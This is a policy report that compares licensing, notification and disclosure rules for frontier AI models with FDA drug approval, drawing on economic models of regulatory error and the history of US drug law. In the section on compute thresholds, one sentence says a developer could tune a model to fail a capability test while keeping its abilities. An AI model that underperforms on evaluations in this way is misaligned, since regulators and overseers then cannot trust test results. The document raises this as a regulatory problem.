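# Licensing or notification for advanced AI: the FDA analogy and the case for and against approval before release

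## What licensing, notification and disclosure mean, and how the FDA decides

Governments can oversee powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models before the public can use them in several ways, which differ mainly in what a developer must do once it has finished a model. The developer may have to ask an authority for permission, or only tell the authority or the public what it has built. Or it may have to do nothing, and answer under ordinary law for any harm that follows. People who want developers to ask permission often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that this comparison has mostly relied on "vague metaphors". A more exact comparison needs definitions of the legal duties and an account of what the FDA does with a new drug.

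### From publishing to asking permission

Disclosure, the lightest duty, requires a developer to publish information such as a safety plan or test results, but no authority decides anything. Notification requires the developer to inform an authority, and the developer may then go ahead unless the authority acts. Some notification rules make the developer wait a fixed number of days after filing and let it proceed if it hears no objection.

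Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. In an approval regime, the licence covers a product, and the authority requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the product may be sold. A licence can also cover the company itself, much as a doctor needs a licence to practise.

| Duty | If the authority stays silent | Who has to make the case | What the authority can do after release |
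|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The product goes out | Nobody beforehand; later, whoever alleges harm | Punish missing or false statements; stopping the product takes some other law |
| Notification | The product goes out | The authority, if it wants to intervene | Investigate, and restrict or recall the product if it has that power |
| Notification with a waiting period | The product goes out when the period ends | The authority, before the deadline, working from the developer's file | The same, often with a power to suspend |
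| Approval | The product stays off the market | The developer, with tests that the authority accepts | Demand further studies, change the conditions of sale, withdraw the approval |
| Licence for the company | The company may not operate | The company, by showing competence and sound controls | Inspect, and suspend or revoke the licence, which can halt all its products at once |

The last column is the least fixed. A legislature can attach recall power to any of these duties, or leave it out.

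The default rule matters most when an authority is short of staff. Under an approval regime, an overloaded authority holds back good products along with bad ones, while under notification it lets both through. In the United States, the Constitution may also limit how much of the burden of proof the law can place on developers. Courts there presume that a prior restraint on speech is invalid, but it is unsettled whether a model's code or output counts as speech. If it does, the government might have to justify each refusal.

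The names that statutes give these processes are unreliable. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, which makes this registration a form of approval. They describe ordinary registration as closer to ticking a box. For example, someone who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days but does not need the department's approval. A voluntary or notice-only process can also become de facto licensing if developers cannot in practice release a product without passing it.

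Even light duties such as disclosure need enforcement. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must post results in a federal database, but Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules. Sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late, but officials had avoided imposing the fines. An approval regime has an advantage here because it combines mandatory testing with a veto, a combination central to Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The agency does not have to pursue a company for its test data, because the company cannot sell its product without submitting them.

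One reason to license a company rather than review each product is that an AI model may do damage before any release. Thieves could steal it, staff could leak it, or the developer could use it internally and never offer it to the public. Guha and colleagues report these as the main reasons proponents give for licensing development as well as deployment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, adds that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a rule about one model misses much of the risk. However, licensing a company is less precise than reviewing each product, because evidence of good procedures is only indirect evidence about any particular model.

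### A new drug's path through the FDA

Before a company may give a new drug to people, it files an Investigational New Drug application (IND) containing animal data, manufacturing details and the plans for its trials. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal rules, the IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a trial. So the gate to human testing, where a drug could first hurt someone, works by notification with a waiting period. (The agency's public guide to clinical research, FDA's *Step 3*, nonetheless uses the word "approval" for it.)

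The FDA can impose a hold if a trial would expose people to unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators lack the right qualifications, or if the file is misleading or lacks the information needed to judge the risk. It can also put a later trial on hold if the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's objectives. An official may give the order by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Once the company submits a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to answer, but unlike before the hold, the trial can't go ahead just because the agency misses its deadline. According to the FDA, holds are rare and reviewers more often send comments to improve the trial.

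Human testing then runs through three phases. Phase 1 looks for a tolerable dose and acute side effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients who have the disease. It includes too few patients to establish that the drug works, but it helps the company design the trials that follow. Phase 3 has to show a benefit in a defined group of patients, and it supplies most of the safety data. The participant numbers below are the FDA's. The durations and success rates are averages across many kinds of drug, taken from *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department.

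| Stage | Participants | Average length in months | Share that goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | none | 31.2 | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 27.8 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | 34.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 38.0 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | none | 16.2 | 88.3% (approval) |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that about 8.5% of laboratory candidates reach the market, as do 12.5% of those that enter Phase 1. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished. With the overlap that Sertkaya and Berger assume, a successful drug takes a little over seven years from its first human trial to approval. The FDA's guide says only 25–30% of drugs move on from Phase 3, compared with 65.5% here. The 65.5% figure is probably better, because it comes from published studies and is part of a full set of estimates,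 but using the FDA's figure would cut the overall odds by more than half.

By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, about 14 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the FDA as a finished application, and the agency rejects fewer than two. The veto matters more than those few rejections suggest. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more because the regulator sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves, and that the system's main cost is those experiments, not the agency's decision. Consistent with this, Sertkaya and Berger attribute 68% of out-of-pocket costs to the three trial phases and 2% to the review. But many of the failed drugs did not work, and companies would have dropped some of them under any rule, so the success rates alone cannot show how many were dropped because of the FDA's standard.

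### The application, the clock and the decision

A company that still considers its drug safe and effective after Phase 3 submits a marketing application. Under the FDA's guide, the application should include adequate data from two large controlled trials. That standard dates from the 1960s and has long had exceptions, such as for rare diseases. Marty Makary wrote while he was FDA commissioner that the agency would begin to require only one such trial, according to The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*.

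The FDA's review targets come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay fees and the agency commits itself to timetables. The FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications to market a new drug within 10 months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission. For priority applications the target is 6 months, as RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported. Counted from submission, the targets are 12 and 8 months. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter to the agency from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives the same figures as the current median approval times. The 16.2 months in the table is longer in part because it includes the time companies spend answering questions and amending their applications.

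These targets bind the agency's performance and do not change the default rule. If the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market.

Many applications fail at the first attempt. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for priority and 68% for standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024. When the FDA doesn't approve an application, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why, and the company can fix the problem and resubmit. The eventual approval rate of 88.3% comes from older data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good share of refusals only delay approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members bear the cost of these delays, complains about them and blames manufacturing and factory problems for much of the delay. A badly made drug could also harm patients.

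The FDA has not settled how fast it can safely review drugs. In July 2025 it announced a pilot, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, that aimed to cut reviews of selected drugs to one or two months. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, objected in The Scientist that reviewers normally analyse a company's material from scratch, and that he could not see where the FDA would find the resources to do so in that time. By November 2026 the agency had quietly shelved the pilot, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. The same month, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, described an agency still short of people after a mass departure of staff in 2025. If the shortage slows reviews, drugs will have to wait under the default rule. The latest performance report shows no general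 slowdown (the FDA met all ten of its review goals for fiscal year 2024), but its data stop in September 2025.

The FDA's current fee authorisation expires in September 2027, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The proposed successor would let the agency extend a deadline once while a company deals with faults inspectors found at a factory.

### After approval

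Trials miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 and a trial gives the drug to 3,000 people, there is only about a one-in-four chance that even one case will appear, and one case would prove little. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval, which is called post-market surveillance. It can require further studies (Phase 4, with several thousand patients), collect reports of adverse events, inspect factories, change the label and take the drug off the market. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that Phase 4 studies account for about 24% of a drug's out-of-pocket development cost.

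Besides their legal obligations, companies have a commercial reason to behave well. Most of a drug company's profit comes from its newest products, as Carpenter and Ezell note, so even a firm with drugs already on the market will need the regulator's goodwill to get the next one approved.

The FDA sets requirements for medical devices according to their risk. Most low-risk devices (Class I) are exempt from review before sale, most moderate-risk devices (Class II) need a premarket notification called a 510(k), and most high-risk devices (Class III) need approval, according to *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. The 510(k) is a notification mainly in name. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA must find a new device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale before the new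 device can be sold.

### Frontier models, evaluations and compute thresholds

Proposals to apply any of this to AI usually concern frontier models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Under this definition, a model can stop counting as frontier AI when more capable models appear, even if it hasn't changed.

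An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check, for example, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and whether it refuses to. Evaluations play the role that clinical trials play in drug approval, but Guha and colleagues stress a difference. Tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as a crash test imitates a common kind of accident, but a general-purpose model has uses that are still unknown when its developer finishes it.

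A law also has to state which models it covers. Many proposals use a compute threshold, which covers any model whose training took more than a set amount of calculation. Engineers count this calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Proposals use compute because it can be counted, while researchers have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

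Compute, however, is only a rough proxy for capability. Guha and colleagues note that better algorithms let smaller models do what once required larger ones, so regulators may have to keep lowering the limit. Developers and users can also improve a model after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. A fixed limit also encourages companies to stay just below it. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, the chipmaker Nvidia designed a slower one that fell below the limit. Regulators could use test scores instead of compute, but a developer could tune a model to fail the test while keeping its abilities. A rule that covers too many models could also overwhelm the authority that registers them. In 2023 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already held more than 120,000, and even a small fraction of those could have been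 too many to handle.

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether frontier models should need approval, and the dispute covers four questions. The first is speed, because a review of eight to twelve months is short compared with years of drug trials but long in a field where developers release new models several times a year. The second is the effect on innovation, including whether compliance costs would keep smaller companies out. The third is capture, which happens when a regulator's decisions come to favour the companies it regulates. It worries people on both sides, since companies have a reason to influence an authority that holds a veto, and an authority without one may depend on developers for its information. The fourth, still unresolved, is whether tests can show that a model is safe, which an approval regime has to assume.

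## What economic models say about permission versus notice

A regulator with incomplete information about new products will sometimes allow a harmful one and sometimes hold back a good one. Requiring permission makes harmful releases rarer, but more good products arrive late or never. Requiring only notice does the reverse. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off, mostly with medicines in mind. The models can't settle which rule suits AI, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured. They are useful for working out which quantities matter and how a rule changes what companies do long before an official reviews their submission.

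### Two errors and unequal blame

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives examples of two errors: approving a harmful drug and delaying a beneficial one. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. An FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the drug. As an example of delay, a critic of the FDA estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that this critic used no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study confirming his figure.

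Deaths from delay are usually harder to count, which helps explain why regulators get more blame for harmful releases. The Vioxx patients had all taken one company's drug. People who died for lack of a beta-blocker died of heart disease, so their families had no reason to blame the FDA. The history of US drug law fits this pattern. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) recounts how Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938 after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and again in 1962 after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

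Carpenter and Ting represent this caution with a number, the amount by which the quality their regulator demands exceeds what the company would demand. This gap can stand for the extra margin that a legislature afraid of a disaster would insist on. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose critics judge each decision once the facts are known. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information, so some delay may protect the regulator without making anyone safer.

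Patient groups for particular diseases often lobby regulators for faster approval, while consumer safety groups lobby for more caution. Notification could also reverse the incentive toward caution, because an official who lets a filing pass hasn't endorsed the product, but one who stops a popular product has to defend the decision.

### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

If victims can sue for harm, society may not need safety rules. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and officials don't need to know what those precautions are. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability works better than regulation.

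The choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors. The first is who knows more about the risk. If the company does, liability lets it use that knowledge, whereas a regulator may set the wrong rule. The second is whether the company could pay for the harm, since the threat of paying $100 billion does little to deter a company worth $10 billion. The third is whether victims would sue, because they may not know what hurt them or be able to prove it. The fourth is administrative cost, which is lower under liability because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone.

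The two middle conditions compound each other. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause $100 billion of harm, and victims have an even chance of tracing the harm to it and winning. Its expected payment is $5 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only a twentieth of the harm when choosing precautions.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), a companion paper, turns these considerations into a formal model. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Neither is always better than the other, and using both is generally better than using one. Shavell (1983) also concluded, in a working paper, that direct constraints should apply to activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

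Shavell's conditions conflict for frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but the worst harms people fear would exceed any developer's assets, which favours rules in advance. Shavell's argument for such rules does not by itself support requiring approval, because a legislature could instead require specific precautions or a filing that lets officials intervene.

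### Why a veto makes companies produce evidence

Requiring approval before release affects testing differently from most other rules. A company that profits from a product whether or not it is harmful has little reason to look for evidence of harm. In the model in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), an unregulated company runs no tests, releases its product at once and never withdraws it. That result depends on the strong assumption that customers don't react to evidence of harm, so the company earns the same either way. AI developers do test without being legally required to, partly because customers can leave. But a company still has reason to stop testing once further tests are no longer profitable, and a regulator's power to veto release can change when that happens.

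Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two tests, each with a public result of pass or fail. At each stage it can submit the product, test again or give up, and both testing and submitting cost money.

In an invented example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.32. The company privately knows whether its product is the stronger type, with an expected quality of 3/10, or the weaker type, with 2/10. Each passed test adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, and each failed test adds one only to the denominator. Neither product qualifies without testing. One pass raises the stronger product to 4/11, or about 0.36, which is enough. The weaker product reaches only 3/11, or about 0.27, after one pass and needs a second to reach 4/12, or about 0.33. Without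 the regulator's veto, the company could have sold either product untested.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, companies with the most promising products tend to submit early, while the others test more or drop out. The regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard, and the products it approves often only just meet it. After short testing, it is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, for which tests are cheap, and after long testing, from small ones. Carpenter and Ting checked their predictions against about 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs and found support for the less obvious one, that under certain conditions wrongful approvals become rarer as companies get larger. The data are observational, so other differences between large and small companies could explain some of this pattern.

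Henry and Ottaviani studied how much testing a company will pay for before it gives up. In their model the company pays for research, everyone sees the results, and approval is final. The company earns a fixed amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator, who may be a regulator or a buyer, gains from a good product and loses from a bad one. If *q* is the probability that the product is good, an evaluator who has to decide immediately approves when

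*q* × (gain from a good product) ≥ (1 − *q*) × (loss from a bad product).

If a good product brings 10 units and a bad one costs 30, the evaluator approves once *q* reaches 75%.

When the company can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request, it tests until *q* reaches that point and then applies. An evaluator who can keep asking for more evidence will demand a higher probability, because the company pays for the tests. But a higher target makes research a worse investment for the company, which then gives up after less bad news. A stronger veto therefore produces more evidence about the products that are approved, but less about those the company abandons.

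The table illustrates this with invented cutoffs for 1,000 products that each start with a 50% chance of being good. With unbiased tests, the share of products that reach the upper cutoff before the lower one is (50% − lower) ÷ (upper − lower).

| | One request | Repeated demands for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company gives up when *q* falls to | 10% | 25% |
| Evaluator approves when *q* reaches | 75% | 95% |
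| Products approved | 615 | 357 |
| Bad products approved | 154 | 18 |
| Good products abandoned | 38 | 161 |

The stronger veto keeps 136 bad products off the market but also loses 123 good ones. The evaluator never refuses those 123 products, so they wouldn't appear in any count of its rejections.

Henry and Ottaviani also found that a regulator does better if it commits, before research starts, to a more lenient standard than the one it would later be tempted to impose. Lowering the standard slightly does the regulator little harm and keeps the company testing for longer. The company gains too, because approval becomes more likely. An AI regulator that kept adding tests as results came in would lose this advantage.

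In the model, the best arrangement for society depends on the costs of research and delay. If both cost nothing, a regulator that commits to a standard in advance never wrongly approves or wrongly rejects a product. As the costs rise, society eventually does better with the single request, which gives the regulator the least power, because a regulator with more power ignores both the company's research costs and its gains from approval. If delay is costly enough, the single request is best no matter how little research costs.

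This seems to favour light rules in a field that moves as fast as AI. However, even the single request leaves the decision with someone who sees all the evidence and bears the harm. Henry and Ottaviani compare it to the early twentieth century, when doctors used verified information about a drug to decide whether to use it. An AI model, by contrast, can hurt people who never chose to use it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with its help. The economic model also assumes that reports are truthful. It therefore supports truthful disclosure to buyers who bear the risk, which is more demanding than ordinary notification.

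Extra tests may also help people other than the company and its regulator. Carpenter (2024) points out in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that whether more testing is desirable depends partly on how far the results are a public good. If one developer's tests help others avoid the same fault, a veto could have value beyond the approval decisions themselves.

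### When an authority can take a product back

Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as irreversible, but a regulator with recall power can reverse a mistaken approval. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani add a second phase, in which evidence continues to arrive after release. This evidence has no direct cost, but if the product is harmful, the public suffers while the evidence accumulates. The best policy for society sets three cutoffs for the probability that the product is good: a low one for abandoning it, a high one for releasing it, and another for withdrawing it if later evidence lowers the probability.

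They then compare three ways of steering a company towards these decisions. Under liability, the company pays for as long as a harmful product stays on sale. If it also captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm leads it to the best decisions for society. But some products, such as vaccines that slow the spread of a disease, also benefit people who never pay for them. Full liability then leads the company to abandon research and withdraw products too early.

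An authority can instead order a product off the market once the evidence turns bad enough. Henry and colleagues show that the company then persists with research for longer than it would under liability that led it to withdraw the product at the same point, because it keeps what it earned before withdrawal. Even if it needs no permission, a company with a doubtful product has a reason to test before release, because launching close to the withdrawal point would earn it almost nothing. A credible recall power can therefore encourage testing in advance under a notification system, although a company confident enough in its product will still release it immediately.

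The third option combines approval before release with the power to withdraw. When the benefits to outsiders are large, the main danger is that companies do too little research, so the authority should set lenient standards for both decisions and companies should face no liability. When those benefits are smaller, the best mix keeps the approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and uses liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If society can use only liability or only approval with withdrawal, liability is better when the benefits to outsiders are small.

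It is hard to say where AI falls. A model that speeds up medical research could benefit many people whom its developer can't charge, which would favour lenient approval and little liability. But these results assume that the company pays its full liability, which Shavell's second condition calls into question, and that withdrawal works. A developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't retrieve the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it.

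### The value of waiting

Irreversible harm is a further reason to delay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. People who wait can still build later, but people who build can't restore the land if they learn it was worth more untouched. Building now therefore gives up the chance to decide with better information, and even a decision-maker with no aversion to risk should count that loss.

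Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing 100 units of benefit, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing 300 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20 units, so it seems worthwhile. But if waiting a month would reduce the benefit by 10 units and reveal for certain whether the model is safe, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 units. If a recall could limit the harm to 30 units, immediate release would be worth 80 − 6 = 74 units, slightly more than waiting.

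Delaying release helps only if officials or the developer learn something in the meantime. If the month of tests reveals nothing and the developer releases the model anyway, the expected value falls from 20 to 12. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses a case where nobody can learn more about an activity's effects until it has begun, and where undoing it is costly. If AI risks appear only in real use, officials may learn less from a long review than from a small, reversible release to selected users. The case for delay is stronger for dangers that testers can find before release and that a recall could not contain.

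### A worked comparison

A second invented example compares approval and notice. Of 100 AI models, 2 are dangerous and would each do 1,000 units of harm. The other 98 are safe, and each brings 10 units of benefit a month. An approval review takes one month. It keeps 80% of the dangerous models off the market, but wrongly delays 5% of the safe ones for three more months.

The month of review loses 98 × 10 = 980 units of benefit. Wrongful holds affect 4.9 safe models on average and lose another 4.9 × 3 × 10 = 147 units. Review misses 0.4 dangerous models on average, which do 400 units of harm. Under notice, developers release all the models immediately, and the loss depends on how much harm a recall prevents.

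| | Approval | Notice, recall prevents half the harm | Notice, recall prevents none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost to delay | 1,127 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm from dangerous models | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total cost | 1,527 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Notice leads to smaller losses than approval if recall prevents half the harm, but larger losses if recall prevents none. In the table, dangerous models that pass review cannot be recalled. If recall also halved the harm from those models, total losses under approval would be 1,327 units, still more than under notice. Even a review that caught every dangerous model would then do worse than notice, because it would prevent 1,000 units of harm but cause 1,127 units of losses from delay.

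With no useful recall, approval wins only if review catches more than 1,127 ÷ 2,000, or about 56%, of the dangerous models. Tests of frontier models may or may not be that accurate. Even with the 80% catch rate, approval loses its advantage if the basic review takes longer than about a month and a half. A review of eight months, the FDA's target for priority drugs counted from submission, would cause 7,840 units of loss from delay, before counting any wrongful holds. Each dangerous model would have to do about 5,000 units of harm to justify a review that long.

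The example leaves out deterrence, which could change the result in either direction. If developers repaired one of the two dangerous models before submitting it because they expected a review, the loss under approval would fall to about 1,340 units. But review could also lead them to abandon good models, as in Henry and Ottaviani's analysis. If they abandoned five safe models that would each have brought 10 units a month for two years, the loss would be 1,200 units, more than the entire loss from delay in the table. Notice with recall power or liability would also deter some dangerous releases, so a fair comparison would have to include the difference in deterrence between the two systems.

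The example may also overstate the loss from delay, because users who wait a month for a new model lose only its improvement over the one they already have. On the other hand, the example leaves out the cost of the review itself and assumes that officials never recall a safe model by mistake.

The most serious omission is that nobody knows the probabilities. With no useful recall, approval is better if at least about 1.4 in every 100 models are dangerous, so notice is better at one in 100 and approval at two in 100. Developers have released too few frontier models for anyone to know from experience which of those rates is closer to the truth. Rare disasters make the problem worse. If there were also a 1% chance that one of the 100 models would do a million units of harm, that would add 10,000 units to the expected harm, far more than everything else in the table. If the chance were one in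 100,000, it would add only 10.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly, partly because people can't assign reliable probabilities to its harms. Carpenter suggests in his draft that working through possible scenarios may matter at least as much as estimating their probabilities. He also applies the logic of waiting to the rules themselves, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If he is right, a legislature could try a limited approval rule and repeal it if reviews caught too little, though users would not recover the benefits they lost to delay.

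## What drug approval did to safety, speed and innovation

To choose between approval and notification, it helps to know how many bad products each stops and how many good ones each keeps off the market. American drug law offers some evidence. Between 1906 and 1962, Congress went from policing drugs after sale to requiring a kind of notification before sale, and then to requiring approval. Far fewer new drugs reached the market after the switch to approval, but researchers still disagree about how many of the missing drugs would have helped patients.

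### From honest labels to proof of effect

The economic historian Marc Law doubts that competition alone would have kept sellers of medicine honest, partly because buyers often can't tell when they have been cheated. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after journalists had exposed dangerous ingredients in popular remedies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the law dealt mainly with labels. Sellers had to state on the label how a drug differed from its standard formula, and officials enforced this once the drug was on sale.

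The 1906 law required no tests, so nothing stopped a company in 1937 from selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a toxic solvent that killed more than a hundred people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to file an application with evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The 1938 rule, often treated as the start of drug approval, was closer to notification with a waiting period and a veto. According to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the FDA had at most 180 days to reject an application that didn't adequately show the drug was safe. If the FDA didn't reject it in that time, the company could start selling the drug. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

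In hearings that began in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee heard that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs and selling them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Peltzman doubts that this complaint about wasted money would have produced a law without thalidomide, which was causing birth defects in Europe when mothers took it during pregnancy. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the law barely regulated.

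The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug had the effects its maker claimed. They also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency power to change or stop human trials.

| Law | What the company had to do before sale | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Label the drug accurately | The drug went on sale |
| 1938 | File evidence that the drug was safe | The drug could go on sale after 180 days at most |
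| 1962 | Prove safety and effectiveness, using trials that the FDA could control | The drug stayed off the market |

Thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 rules than its prominence in their history suggests. The FDA stopped it with the veto it already had. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, adds that the agency was still reviewing the drug when the birth defects came to light and might well have approved it otherwise. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believed that even the 1962 amendments would not have kept thalidomide out. The new power over trials did address the careless distribution of samples. But the disaster had little to do with whether drugs worked, and it did not show that a drug should be blocked when the FDA fails to respond in time. The best argument for removing the time limit is the risk that an overloaded reviewer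 would miss it.

### Fewer new drugs

Peltzman, an economist, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose single active compound nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell by 68%, from about 298 a year to 94. If the law had mainly removed copies and combinations, the number of new compounds should have fallen less than it did. But some of those compounds were minor variants of older drugs, so we can't tell from the counts alone how many useful ones were lost.

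To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that drug companies want a certain number of drug formulas on the market. That number grows with prescription sales and with spending on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap:

new drugs this year = *k* × (formulas that companies want − formulas already developed).

When Peltzman fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962, *k* was about two-thirds, and the model accounted for 80% of the variation in the yearly counts. Extended past 1962, it predicted about 41 new compounds a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

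Fifteen yearly observations are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The count of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but if the model is wrong about the market, the recovery might never have come even without the new law. The FDA argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of what Congress did.

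Peltzman cites counts by William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, which show that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of discoveries would have hurt both countries, so it does not easily explain why the United States fell behind. Most of the new British drugs also came from companies with large American sales, so the American law probably discouraged some of them too, and the comparison would then understate its effect. However, the baseline covers only two years.

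Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman compared the benefits patients lost by going without effective new drugs with the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He found the losses much larger, with a net cost equal to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. The estimate leaves out drug safety, which he examined separately.

Peltzman's study also uses sales to measure a drug's worth, which works only if doctors find out fairly quickly when a drug fails. A former medical director of a drug company told Kefauver's subcommittee that they didn't, and that by the time a doctor learned the truth about a drug, the company had two new products ready to replace it. Peltzman's conclusion held when he used expert ratings instead of sales. That makes his finding harder to dismiss, although the experts could rate only the drugs that companies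 had introduced, not those that nobody developed.

### How much of the delay came from the agency

Critics called the late arrival of foreign medicines in the United States the "drug lag". Their best-known examples are heart and blood pressure drugs. Between 1963 and 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. From 1962 to 1975 the FDA approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat, both late.

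The same article credits new managers in one FDA division with clearing a backlog of blood-pressure drugs after 1973. Congress had not relaxed the standard of proof, so at least some of the lag came from how officials ran the division. However, the critics picked these cases knowing how the drugs had turned out. A fair count would also include the drugs that other countries accepted early and regretted, such as thalidomide.

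Most of the added time went into trials. Before 1962, drugs took about two years on average to get from the first human tests to approval, according to an estimate Peltzman used. By the mid-1970s that took most of a decade, according to another Cato Institute article, and developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. General inflation explains only a small part of the increase in cost, since American prices roughly doubled over those years.

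Trials take up most of the time between a drug's first human trial and its approval. By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, the FDA's review accounts for only about a fifth of that time, so an instant decision would bring the drug to patients only about 16 months sooner. But companies design their trials to satisfy the FDA's reviewers, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of those trials they would have run if approval weren't required.

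The user fees that Congress introduced in 1992 were meant to speed up the FDA's review, which was the smaller part of the delay. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the decline, or six or seven months per drug, to the fee laws, and most of the effect came before 1997. Critics also worry that the fees buy companies influence over the agency.

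### Whether faster reviews let more harm through

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs those months sooner saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while harmful drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Their published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), put the combined gain to companies and consumers at $14–31 billion.

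The economists calculated the years of life gained from the dollar value of the earlier sales, without observing survivors. At $100,000 per year of life, $31 billion becomes 310,000 years. They made one assumption unfavorable to the fee laws, which was to attribute to them every drug submitted in the period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

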